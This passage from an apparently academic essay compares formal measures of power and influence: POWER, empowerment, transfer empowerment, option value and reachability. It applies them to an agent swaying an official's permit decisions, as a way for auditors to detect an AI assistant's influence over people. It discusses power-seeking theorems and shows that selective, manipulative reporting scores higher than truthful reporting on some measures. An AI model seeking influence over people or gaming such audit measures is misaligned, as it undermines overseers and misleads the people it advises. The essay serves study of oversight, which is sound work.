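Suppose the goals in the permit cases concern only the official's belief about the project. If the agent is silent, she thinks it 30% likely to be sound. A truthful report makes her certain that it is sound, with probability 0.3, or certain that it isn't, with probability 0.7. Treat the three beliefs as separate outcomes with independent, uniform rewards. An agent that can report truthfully now has a POWER of 0.649, and the mentor, whose request leaves her belief unchanged, has 0.5. The same two agents ranked the other way when the goals were about permits, with 0.55 for the honest reporter and 0.65 for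 the mentor.

One natural way to choose a distribution is to aim for neutrality. Tarsney describes ignorance of an agent's goals with a *symmetric* distribution, in which swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely goal. The uniform rewards above are symmetric, and so are the uniform rewards for beliefs. Symmetry requires treating all the outcomes on a list alike, but it doesn't determine whether the list should contain permits, beliefs or both. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends heavily on the distribution. If the only goal in it is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

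The opposite approach is to use the goals the agent is likely to have. Thorstad objects to counting reshuffled goals because, he argues, an agent acts on the values it has. Swapping the values a man gives to helping an old lady across the street and robbing her could turn him into a robber, but it does not follow that he came close to being one. Thorstad makes a related argument in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He says that we want to know what will happen given the choices AI designers make, and that the theorems assume almost nothing about those choices. Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

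These objections are strong when we want to predict what an agent will do, but they matter less when we want to measure how much influence it has. The mentor may be too scrupulous ever to ask for an unsound project, but he could get one approved, and the official would be right to want to know that. Averaging over goals he doesn't have is a reasonable way to measure what he could do.

In the simplest case, the distribution contains a single goal, with a reward of 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. POWER then equals *p*, which is also Dahl's measure in these cases. If the single goal is a refusal instead, POWER is 1 for every agent in the table, because they can all get a refusal by doing nothing. An auditor who worries that an assistant could, for example, get unsafe projects approved would do better to put that goal into the distribution than to rely on a neutral distribution to give it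 enough weight.

### Knowing what to say

Even with the right states and goals, POWER assumes that the agent knows the best thing to do. Turner and colleagues point out that although there is a policy under which a person picks the winning lottery ticket, it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win the lottery.

Persuasion is like such a lottery. There may be a message the assistant could write that would persuade almost anyone, and the optimal policy sends it even if the assistant has no way to find it.

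In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for such limited agents. It replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows about. Their example has five final outcomes, two of which an agent could reach only by finding the right action among an astronomical number. While the agent knows how to reach only the other three, its POWER is 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Once it has learned to reach all five, its POWER is 5/6.

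The two versions give different values for the agent that believes 30% of projects are sound when the official knows that only 20% are. An ideal persuader could get 40% of projects approved, so the original POWER is 0.567. The official refuses everything this agent recommends, so the limited version is 0.5. The lower figure better reflects what the agent can achieve this week, but it could rise to 0.567 as soon as the agent learns the correct rate, even if neither the official nor what the agent controls changes.

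## Testing empowerment: how much the agent's actions change what is sensed

Unlike POWER, empowerment can be computed without choosing a distribution of goals. The modeller instead chooses a sensor, which is some part of the future world, and calculates how much information the agent's actions could carry into it. An agent has high empowerment if its actions can produce many clearly different sensor readings, whether or not anyone would want those readings.

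### Measuring control in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, and a foregone conclusion carries none. In general, the uncertainty (or *entropy*) about whether an event with probability *x* will happen is:

h(*x*) = −*x* log<sub>2</sub> *x* − (1 − *x*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *x*)

Suppose the old mentor tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to ask the official for a grant. She approves nine in ten of his requests and never gives a grant he hasn't requested, so she gives one on 45% of days. Someone who knows only that figure has 0.99 bits of uncertainty about today's decision. If they learn that the mentor didn't ask, no uncertainty remains, because she will certainly not give a grant. If they learn that he did, a grant is 90% likely, which leaves 0.47 bits. The two cases are equally likely, so the average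 is 0.23 bits, and knowing whether he asked removes 0.76 bits of uncertainty. That reduction is the *mutual information* between the request and the decision, and it can serve as a measure of the mentor's control.

The mutual information depends on how often the mentor asks. If he asked every day, knowing that he had asked would not help predict her decision, so the mutual information would be 0. The highest value that any pattern of asking can reach is the *channel capacity*, the engineering term for the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. The mentor reaches it by asking on about 46% of days, but the value still rounds to 0.76 bits.

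Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 by treating the path from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings as a line of this kind:

Empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the agent's action or sequence of actions, *S* is the later reading, and *I* is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over every way of choosing among the actions, so the mentor's actual habits don't affect it.

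An agent's actions can match what is sensed without causing it. Suppose a clerk hears about an official's decisions early and always "recommends" what she has already decided. His recommendations match her decisions perfectly, but he has no influence on them. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, setting the action from outside and observing what follows. If someone made the clerk recommend at random, the match would disappear, so his empowerment over her decisions is 0. Dahl likewise concluded that the man who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no influence over them.

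### The box on the grid

When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. In the first demonstration, an agent in a maze of 10 by 10 squares could step in four directions or stand still. Its sensor reading was its location after five steps. Empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits depending on where the agent started. Converted back into squares, that is a range of 11 to 46 squares within reach.

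Another early experiment that Salge and colleagues review shows how much empowerment depends on the sensor. An agent moves around an open grid with a box in the middle. The agent can push the box in two of the four versions and can't in the other two. In one version of each pair it senses the box's position, and in the other it senses only its own.

If the box won't move, it is an obstacle that lowers empowerment on the squares beside it, whether or not the agent can sense it. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is the same on every square, as if there were no box. If the agent can do both, empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. The last two cases differ only in what the agent can sense.

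If an official replaces the box and the sensor doesn't record her decisions, an agent that can sway her at will scores no higher on empowerment than one that can't.

### Values for the permit cases

In the permit cases, the official grants only if the agent acts, and then with probability *p*. A grant therefore proves that the agent acted, while a refusal may follow either way. If the agent acts with probability *q*, the mutual information between its action and the decision is h(*qp*) − *q* h(*p*). Choosing the best *q* gives the capacity of a channel that errs in only one direction:

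Empowerment = log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>(1 − *p*)/*p*</sup>)

Salge and colleagues do not discuss these cases, so the values in the table come from applying their definition to them. Each column uses a different sensor. In the informational case, the agent chooses between silence and one reporting rule before it looks at the project. In the reputational case, the agent chooses whether to keep its promise, and the official decides whether to hand the matter over tomorrow.

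| Case | *p* | Her decision | Her belief about the project | What reaches her | The agent's own holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official who ignores the agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truthful report | 0.3 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Selective report | 0.6 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentor's request | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Promise kept | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When her decision is the sensor, empowerment detects all three kinds of influence. It is 0 if she ignores the agent, and it also reflects smaller changes in how she responds. For example, if she had to be 75% sure before granting, selective reporting would give 0.25 bits instead of 0.41. Empowerment ranks the cases in the same order as POWER, but the gaps between them differ. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.24 bits, slightly more than raising it from 0.3 to 0.6, because a refusal is as informative as a grant only when reliability is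 complete.

Influence counts toward empowerment even when the effect is not what the agent asked for. In Dahl's example, a father's requests to mow the lawn make his son go swimming instead. If the son always went swimming when asked to mow and never otherwise, the father would have one bit of empowerment.

Empowerment can also deal with Nagel's criticism about anticipated reactions, where the official grants nine projects in ten before her mentor asks. If she refused nine times in ten when he objected to a project, his choice between silence and an objection would give him 0.53 bits of empowerment. Because empowerment is a maximum, it includes this influence as long as the modeller lists the objection among the mentor's possible actions, whereas Dahl's subtraction includes it only if someone thinks to compare an objection with silence.

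The formula doesn't distinguish influence over people from influence over machines. With the sensor on the machine's stamp, the matching levers also score 0.18, 0.41, 0.76 and 1. The modeller makes that distinction by choosing where to put the sensor, much as Dahl made it by applying his definition only to people.

Even so, choosing where to place the sensor lets an auditor detect influence over a person even when the agent doesn't need that influence. POWER no longer registered the mentor's influence over the official once he had a key to her stamp cabinet. If the sensor is on her decision rather than the permit, his empowerment is 0.76 with or without the key, and it falls to 0 if she stops listening.

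It may still be unclear what influenced her decision. Bribes and threats can change it too, so an auditor interested in talk would also have to restrict the agent's actions to things it can say.

### Influence that misses the sensor

If the sensor covers only the agent's own position or holdings, the agent's influence over the official adds 0 bits to its empowerment in every case. This limits the claim that the formalism treats a chimpanzee's social status like the sugar around a bacterium. Status adds to the chimpanzee's empowerment only if the deference of others changes what it senses, for example because they let it reach more of the food.

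The inventors of empowerment wanted an agent to be able to compute it from local dynamics, without knowing the whole system. Turner objects that empowerment misses non-local control. Suppose an adviser gets a dam built in another country by sending one letter and never hears about it again. The dam adds nothing to the adviser's empowerment, because empowerment counts only effects the adviser can sense. A sensor on the dam would correct this, but the modeller would need to know in advance where to put it.

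Empowerment also leaves out effects that come after the chosen number of steps. An agent that starts too far from the box to reach it in that many steps gets the same score as if the box were absent. Likewise, suppose the agent sends the official her promised figures at six in the evening, she decides at nine the next morning, and each step in the model is one hour. With a five-step horizon, keeping the promise adds 0 bits. A fifteen-step horizon includes her decision, but if the agent has five possible actions an hour, there are about 30 billion sequences to consider. Salge and colleagues describe approximations that keep only the most useful sequences, but a modeller would have to check that these still included sending the figures.

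Averaging over states of the world can also hide influence. Salge and colleagues distinguish general empowerment, which ignores what state the world is in, from empowerment in a known state. Suppose the official does what the agent asks on half of all days, and on the other half she is in a bad mood and does the opposite. An agent that can't tell her moods apart has 0 bits of empowerment over her decision, while one that can has 1 bit every day, because it can ask for the opposite of what it wants when she is in a bad mood. A modeller who averages over her moods will therefore miss the influence of an agent that can recognise them.

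A sensor can also record too much. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has ever taken. Every sequence of actions then gives a different reading, so empowerment is the same everywhere and can't be used to tell which situations are better. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful and knowledgeable that no situation stands out to them.

Empowerment can give trivial choices too much weight even with an ordinary sensor. Suppose the official ignores the agent's views on permits but lets it pick one of eight typefaces for her letters. With a sensor on the finished letter, the agent's empowerment is 3 bits, while complete control over whether a permit is granted would give it only 1 bit. POWER had a similar problem with transcripts and with ways of counting sheep.

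### Pointing the channel at another agent

In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed measuring the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's sensor, which is one form of *transfer empowerment*. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used it to control a villain in a dungeon game. The villain chooses the action with the highest *coupled empowerment*, a weighted sum of its own empowerment (default weight 0.5), the player's empowerment (−0.5) and transfer empowerment from the villain to the player (0.1). The transfer term keeps the villain in a position to affect the player later, even when it can't do any harm yet.

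The villain found ways to injure the player, although none of these terms refers to injury. When it could push, it shoved the player into lava and blocked the way back. When it could also heal the player, it still pushed them into the lava, then healed them just enough to keep them alive, with too little health to escape. Keeping the player alive raised the villain's own empowerment because it still had someone to control, while the player's empowerment remained low.

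This form of transfer empowerment doesn't separate influence through information or standing from other effects on the player. The player's sensor covers their own health and position as well as nearby characters, so the villain's transfer empowerment was highest on and around the triggers of turrets that could shoot the player. With a lookahead of one step, it was above 0 only where the player could see the villain, so being visible was enough to count as influence. The study was qualitative, and the villain modelled the player as moving at random, so the results show what kind of behaviour the formula rewards but not how strongly real players would react.

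The permit cases show a more basic fault in transfer empowerment to the official's sensor. It doesn't measure the agent's influence over her, because it doesn't fall when she stops listening. An agent that can speak or stay silent has a full bit of empowerment over what reaches her, even if she ignores every word.

Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, avoid this by measuring the channel from one agent's action to the other agent's next action:

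Transfer empowerment = max I(*A*<sub>first agent, now</sub>; *A*<sub>second agent, next</sub>)

The influence now has to pass through the second agent's senses and decision-making. In the permit cases, this gives the values in the "her decision" column, including 0 for the official who ignores the agent. But the measure covers only the next action, so it would miss the promise unless each step lasted a day.

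Agents that learn together may come to rely on their partners' habits instead of watching what their partners do, and then fail when a partner changes. To train better teams, the researchers added transfer empowerment to the reward, which encourages agents to stay responsive to each other. In one task, a speaker knows which landmark is the target and sends symbols to a listener, which has to go there. The harder version had six landmarks, only five symbols, and six obstacles that the listener couldn't see. With the added reward, the listener reached the target in 61.1% of episodes, compared with 40.5% for MADDPG, a standard training method. The obstacle-hit rate fell from 49.4% to 31.1%. In the easy version, with three landmarks and three symbols, there was no gain (91.1%, compared with 92.0% for MADDPG).

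The same researchers also tried *joint empowerment*, which measures the channel from all the agents' actions together to the state that follows. When three agents each had to find a different landmark, 95.9% of episodes succeeded with joint empowerment, compared with 89.9% with transfer empowerment and 80.5% with MADDPG. Joint empowerment also more than halved collisions among three simulated cars. But it treats the team as a single agent, so a high value doesn't show that any member influences another.

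Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, returned to the speaker and listener task with three levels of difficulty. On the hardest, transfer empowerment reduced the average distance from the target from 0.520 to 0.440 and the obstacle-hit rate from 0.603 to 0.266. On the easiest, it increased the distance from 0.221 to 0.414. The researchers also gave trained listeners one fixed symbol at a time to see how they responded. After training with transfer empowerment, one symbol made the listener stop and the others sent it in clearly separate directions, which the researchers describe as nearly perfect control by the speaker. They had set out to make the listener responsive, and in this task that also made it easy to control.

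### Influence held and influence used

In 2019, Jaques and co-authors proposed a related reward called *social influence*. It rewards an agent for its causal effect on other agents' actions, which is estimated by considering how they would have acted if the agent had done something else. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* that the agent gets this reward whether or not the effect benefits itself or those it influences.

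Van der Heiden and colleagues explain that the crucial difference between social influence and transfer empowerment is that social influence is the mutual information between the actions agents actually take. It is not maximized over the actions they could take. In the permit cases, a mentor who asks on half of all days scores 0.76 bits under this definition, and one who asks on one day in a hundred scores 0.07 bits. A mentor who asks every day scores 0, although the official grants nine in ten of his requests.

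Social influence therefore measures the influence an agent exercises, and only if the agent varies its behaviour. An auditor who calculated it from a log of the mentor's daily requests would conclude that the mentor had no influence. Transfer empowerment remains at 0.76, but the auditor could not calculate it from the same log, because the log contains no day without a request.

Social influence did poorly in the speaker and listener experiments. On the hardest 2022 task, the listener's average distance from the target was 1.076, about twice the baseline's. But its obstacle-hit rate was the lowest, at 0.220, perhaps because a listener that stays far from the target meets fewer obstacles. In the 2020 landmark task with three agents, only 61.9% of episodes succeeded. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that the reward interferes with good strategies, since agents must keep varying their actions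 to earn it. That is plausible, but some of the gap may come from a difference in training. They built their own method on MADDPG, which trains the agents centrally, while the social-influence method trains them separately.

### Informing, deferring and manipulating

Two sensors, one on the official's belief about the project and one on her decision, can separate information from deference. A truthful or selective report changes both. The mentor's request changes only her decision, so it scores 0.76 on the decision sensor and 0 on the belief sensor. The kept promise has the same pattern, because the figures have nothing to do with the project. To distinguish the promise from the request, the modeller would need a third sensor on her belief about the agent's reliability.

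None of these sensors separates informing from manipulating. With her decision as the sensor, truthful reporting scores 0.18 and selective reporting 0.41, which is only a difference of degree. With her belief as the sensor, both score 1. Either kind of report always moves her belief away from 0.3, so an observer of her belief could always tell whether the agent had reported or kept silent.

Recording whether each project was sound doesn't help much either. If the sensor covers both the project's soundness and her decision, truthful reporting scores 0.30, still below the 0.48 for an agent that selectively passes unsound projects. A machine that stamped 60% of projects at random would also beat truthful reporting, with a score of 0.41.

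Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment doesn't measure what the reaction looks like or whether it is good, and they rely on the task's ordinary reward to select useful reactions. An auditor would need a comparable standard, such as how many correct decisions the official makes.

### A person's openness is the agent's influence

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that helps explain why the channel can't make this distinction. The paper defines an agent's *plasticity* as how much its observations influence its actions. The formula uses a form of *directed information*, which counts only the information flowing from one side's earlier signals to the other's later ones.

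They then observe that an agent and its environment are the same kind of mathematical object, since each takes the history so far and produces the next signal. If the two swap places, the environment's influence on the agent becomes an agent's influence on its environment. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment.

The environment can be another agent. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob play poker, and each observes the other's actions. Alice's plasticity is then Bob's empowerment, and vice versa. A player with more chips can place more kinds of bet, so Alice's chips increase both her empowerment and Bob's plasticity, which is how much he could be influenced. The measure again combines what a player owns with what she can make the other player do.

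In the permit cases, the agent's influence over the official's decision and her responsiveness to the agent are the same number of bits. The agent's influence is 0 only if nothing it says affects her decision, and then she can't act on a truthful report either. By this measure, an assistant with no influence over its users would be useless as a source of advice.

The equality holds for a particular agent paired with a particular environment, without a maximum over what either could do. It therefore concerns influence actually exercised, like the social-influence reward, and misses influence in the same cases. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent has zero plasticity in any deterministic environment, because nothing it observes could have been otherwise. If an official's mentor asks every day without fail, she would have zero plasticity towards him even if she always obeyed. They also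 allow for a maximum over a set of possible environments, which would include mentors who sometimes don't ask.

They also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same pair of intervals can't add up to more than a limit, which grows with the length of the intervals and the number of available signals. They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the light changes at random whatever the mouse does, so the mouse has the most to observe and no control. In the room at the other end, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse has nothing new to observe. For two agents in conversation, the theorem limits the sum of their influence on each other, but this would rarely matter in a long discussion because the limit would be high.

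### Treating other agents as noise

Shah and colleagues extend empowerment to groups in a different way. Each agent has a sensor on its own future state, which receives the agent's own actions as signal and the effects of other agents' actions as interference. Each agent's best way of probing its surroundings depends on how the others probe theirs, so the method adjusts each agent's probing in turn until no agent can do better by changing only its own. Approximating the dynamics as linear makes this practical for large groups.

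The first test links two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent can apply torque at its own hinge and senses its own angle. When both try to maximize their own empowerment and one is much stronger, it tends to swing upright and stay there while the tendon restrains the other. When their strengths are similar, both can reach the upright position, though each generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent does. If one agent instead tries to maximize the other's empowerment, the other can get upright at strengths that would otherwise be too low.

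In the second test, 125 simulated birds each control their own heading. When the birds follow the usual rule of aligning with their neighbours, average empowerment falls as the flock converges on one direction. When each bird maximizes its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams flying in opposite directions. In a variant with 100 birds, 99 try to maximize the empowerment of the other bird, the leader. The 99 align with one another, and the leader flies the opposite way.

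These results show that agents can come to dominate others without having that as a goal. They don't provide a measure of dominance, because the stronger pendulum's score reflects only how well it controls its own angle. Shah and colleagues say that empowerment could in principle quantify influence over others, but they leave this to future work. Their method already estimates how strongly each agent's actions would shift every other agent's state, which is one ingredient of such a measure. It currently treats this influence as noise that lowers the affected agent's score, and adds it to the interference from the rest of the group.

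## Testing option value: which outcomes the agent keeps within reach

To measure option value, the modeller needs a list of outcomes and a rule for when the agent counts as able to reach one, but not a distribution of goals or a sensor. The rule matters a great deal for influence over people, because it is rarely certain that they will do what an agent wants.

### Keeping options open

The idea of option value comes from economics. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses a set of options now and picks one from it later. If she already knew she would take the bus, having both a bus pass and a bicycle would be worth no more to her than having the pass alone. Kreps allows her to prefer the pair to either one alone, and assumes that a set is always at least as good as any part of it.

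This makes sense if she doesn't yet know what she will want. Suppose half of all mornings are wet. On wet mornings the bus is worth 1 to her and the bicycle 0, and on dry ones the bicycle is worth 1 and the bus 0.5. The pass alone is worth 0.75 on average and the bicycle alone 0.5, but the two together are worth 1. Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, writes Kreps's formula for the value of a set *A* as:

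V(*A*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> μ(*s*) max<sub>*x* in *A*</sub> *u*<sub>*s*</sub>(*x*)

Here *s* is a taste she might turn out to have, μ(*s*) is its weight, and *u*<sub>*s*</sub>(*x*) is what option *x* is worth to someone with that taste.

POWER is the same kind of average, taken over goals instead of tastes. Kreps's chooser is unsure of her own future tastes, while a modeller using POWER is unsure of someone else's goals. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model so that her choices among sets of options reveal an essentially unique collection of possible later preferences. An observer could then, in principle, infer these preferences instead of assuming them.

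### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, leave tastes out. They prove that any ranking of option sets by freedom that meets three plausible conditions must rank them by the number of options they contain. The first condition is that all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

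Comparing a bus and a bicycle with a car and a train shows how counting follows. The bus alone offers as much freedom as the car alone, so after adding the train to each, bus and train offer as much freedom as car and train. The bicycle alone also offers as much freedom as the train alone, so after adding the bus to each, bus and bicycle offer as much freedom as bus and train. The two original pairs therefore offer equal freedom, even for someone who dislikes trains.

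Foster (1993), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, shows that a single scheme can value a set of options either by how many it contains or by its best one, depending on which preferences the modeller considers.

Counting options has a weakness that Pattanaik and Xu recognised. It treats a red car as a new option for someone who can already have a blue one. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) treats two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. Merging outcomes this way would also fix the transcript model that inflated POWER.

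### Outcomes that are only likely

Pattanaik and Xu's count suits a menu from which the chooser gets whatever she picks, but an agent that needs an official's consent for a grant may be refused. There are then at least three ways to count outcomes. A strict rule counts only those the agent can bring about for certain, and a loose rule counts every outcome it has any chance of bringing about. A weighted rule weights each outcome by the highest probability the agent can give it.

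The agent can always get a refusal by doing nothing, so a refusal adds 1 under every rule. The table shows the rules' results for the permit cases, which none of these economists discusses.

| What the agent can do | *p* | Strict | Loose | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that works | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Report truthfully | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Report selectively | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ask, as her old mentor | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
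| Decide for itself, after keeping its promise | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the strict rule, the mentor scores no higher than a stranger the official ignores. He would score 1 even if she granted 999 of every 1,000 requests. Modellers often assume that a machine is perfectly reliable but rarely assume this of a person, so in practice the strict rule would tend to count control of things and leave out influence over people.

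The loose rule shows that the official listens but not how much, and a small change to the model makes the rule useless. If she has a one-in-a-million chance of granting a permit by mistake, even the agent she ignores scores 2.

The weighted rule gives 1 + *p*, so it detects all three kinds of influence and smaller changes in them. All three rules give the matching levers the same score as the official, so none isolates influence over people.

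Weighting by probability also has theoretical support. Nehring (1999) studies preferences when chance decides which set of options a person will have, and describes them as a preference for more opportunities in expectation. The mentor can choose between a grant and a refusal on nine days in ten, and can get only a refusal on the tenth, so the expected number of available outcomes is 1.9. Applying Kreps's formula to each day's set, with uniform tastes, and averaging the results gives 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65, which is the mentor's POWER.

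Krakovna and colleagues add time. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max<sub>π</sub> E[γ<sup>*N*</sup>]

*N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y* under policy π, and a run that never reaches *y* contributes 0 to reachability. If the discount factor γ is 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching *y*. For a grant, that probability is *p*.

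The word "ever" matters if the agent can ask again. Suppose that each day the official has a 1% chance of giving in to a tiresome applicant, regardless of what she did before. An applicant who asks every day for a year has a 97% chance of success, and one who never stops has a reachability of 1, the same as the mentor's. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a value that Krakovna and colleagues use per step in their experiments, the persistent applicant's reachability falls to 0.50, while the mentor's is 0.99 (this arithmetic is not in the paper). The discount factor therefore determines how far persistence can make up for weak influence.

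Discounting also reduces the weight of delayed influence gradually, while a fixed horizon excludes any influence that comes after it. Empowerment with a five-hour horizon did not count the effect of the promised figures, which came fifteen hours later, but reachability with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour still gives the grant a value of 0.86.

### After a quarrel

*Relative reachability* compares two situations. Krakovna and colleagues, who designed it as a penalty for side effects, define it as the average loss of reachability over all states:

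*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison, and |*S*| is the number of states.

Suppose the mentor has one request left to make and permanently falls out with the official, who will now ignore him. How much reachability he loses depends on what the state records and which outcomes the modeller averages over. If the state records only whether there is a permit, the quarrel doesn't change it, and the loss is 0. If the state also records whether the two are on good terms, but the modeller averages only over a grant and a refusal, the loss is 0.9/2, or 0.45.

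If the average includes every combination of permit and friendship, the loss is 0.70. He can no longer reach "friends, refused", which he had for certain, or "friends, granted", which had a reachability of 0.9. He has also lost "estranged, granted", another 0.9, because he could have asked first and quarrelled afterwards. Only "estranged, refused" is still available. (Krakovna and colleagues do not discuss such a case.)

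Now suppose the mentor makes peace with an official who had been ignoring him. The formula gives 0, because it counts only losses. That is a serious defect for an auditor who fears an assistant's influence is growing. Krakovna and colleagues also test a version that uses absolute differences, which would give 0.70 for both making peace and quarrelling.

Comparing outcomes one at a time has an advantage over comparing totals. If the mentor lost his influence over this official on the same day he gained equal influence over an official in another department, his total number of options would stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can miss such an exchange. Relative reachability would register the loss of the first official.

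### A wider set of lotteries

Tarsney ranks situations by power without scoring them. Each strategy available to an agent produces a *lottery*, meaning a probability for every final outcome. On his simplest definition, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more.

With only two outcomes, a lottery is fully described by the chance of a grant. The mentor can produce any chance from 0 to 0.9 by deciding at random whether to ask. The selective reporter can produce any chance from 0 to 0.6, a range that lies inside the mentor's. A higher *p* always gives a strictly larger set, so this definition detects all three kinds of influence and ranks the agents in the expected order. The matching lever offers the same range as the official, so the two tie.

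The ranges are nested because the agent can always keep quiet. Oberman proves more generally that an adviser can produce a wider set of futures as a person follows more of its advice. His proof requires that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done unaided. Otherwise, more influence may narrow the set. For example, if an obedient official took her mentor's mere presence as a request, he could never get her to refuse while he was in the room.

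Tarsney's example of power through other people is a group of friends ordering pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that anyone could get different toppings by suggesting them. Each friend can therefore guarantee any outcome, which Tarsney calls *absolute power*. Several people can have it at once, and it doesn't require owning anything.

He also gives a stricter definition, which requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Extra money might meet this requirement by helping with any goal, but more influence over the official would not, because an agent that wants a refusal can already get one.

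Even the simpler definition can't rank some kinds of influence once the outcomes include whether a project was sound. Suppose there are a hundred projects, 30 of them sound, and the mentor knows nothing about them. He can get 27 sound and 63 unsound projects approved, while the truthful reporter can get all 30 sound ones approved and no unsound ones. Neither can bring about the other's result, so the definition doesn't rank one above the other. An agent that wants only sound projects would rather be the reporter, and one that wants as much built as possible would rather be the mentor.

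### The official's trust or a purse of money

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and also guarantee that an agent whose goals we don't know is more likely to choose the position with more power. He represents the unknown goals by a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences and gives zero probability to agents that care about nothing.

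His proof compares the ability to block any one outcome with the ability to make any one outcome more likely. It can be restated as a choice between influence and money. Four projects are competing for the same site, and the official will draw the winner from a hat containing one ticket per project. She trusts one agent and will remove the ticket of any one project it warns her about, leaving three. A second agent has no influence over her but can buy two extra tickets for any one project, which then has three of the six.

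Suppose an agent is easy to please, so that three projects are worth 1 to it and the fourth is worth 0. It can expect 1 with the official's trust and 5/6 with the money. An agent that is hard to please, with one project worth 1 and the others worth 0, can expect 1/3 with her trust and 1/2 with the money. Whether unknown agents are more likely to choose the trust or the money therefore depends on how many of them are easy to please, and treating all outcomes alike doesn't determine how many are.

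Numerical measures will still produce an answer, as the table shows (the values are not Tarsney's).

| Measure | The official's trust | Money for tickets |
|---|---|---|
| POWER, with independent uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Empowerment over which project wins | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Outcomes weighted by probability | 1.33 | 2.00 |

Money and influence tie under POWER, while influence scores higher under empowerment and money scores higher under the weighted count. Tarsney also considers finding the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes, then averaging those probabilities. Money and influence tie on that measure too, at 0.65. All of these calculations are correct, but each adds its own assumption about how to weigh blocking a bad outcome against promoting a good one. An auditor who reports only that an assistant's influence outweighs its resources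 has adopted one of those assumptions.

The difficulty shrinks as control becomes nearly complete. If the official would throw out any three projects on request, her adviser could choose the winner, and that position would rank above the other two.

### Which outcomes, and whose

All these methods depend on the list of outcomes, much as POWER depends on what the goals cover. If the list contains only permits and possessions, an agent that wins the official's loyalty, changes her beliefs or gains a reputation for reliability counts as having gained nothing until she acts on it. The modeller can add loyalty, beliefs and reputation to the list.

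Merging outcomes between which the agent is indifferent may erase differences in other people's attitudes. If the agent's possible preferences concern only permits, "refused, and she trusts the agent" and "refused, and she doesn't" become a single outcome, and her trust counts only if the model extends to a later permit decision.

Basteck and Lojkine also ask whom an outcome matters to. They call the range of outcomes a person can choose for herself her *freedom*, and the range she can impose on others her *power over others*. Suppose three people take turns choosing one of three objects, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the second and third people both like *a* best and *c* least. The first person can choose any of the three for herself. The second gets *b* if the first takes *a*, and *a* otherwise, so the first can impose either of two outcomes on the second.

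This separates effects on people from effects on oneself, but it doesn't measure the mentor's influence. Basteck and Lojkine hold everyone else's preferences fixed and study procedures in which nobody gains by misreporting theirs. The official decides alone, so she has two outcomes to choose between and the mentor has one, whether or not she defers to him. A modeller could instead build her deference into the procedure by treating the mentor as having a vote that is decisive on nine days in ten. Basteck and Lojkine show that in a yes-or-no vote, a voter's expected number of outcomes is 1 plus their chance of being decisive, so the mentor's is again 1.9.

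Even then, power over someone's outcomes is different from influence over what she does. The person who takes *a* leaves the next person with *b* without changing that person's mind, much as a driver who takes the last parking space leaves the next driver without one.

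## When the person adapts, learns or bargains

In the tests so far, the official has responded to the agent in one fixed way. A real official has goals of her own and can change how she responds. If half the projects the agent recommended turn out to be unsound, she may start checking its recommendations herself. If she knows how much a grant is worth to the agent, she may ask for something in return.

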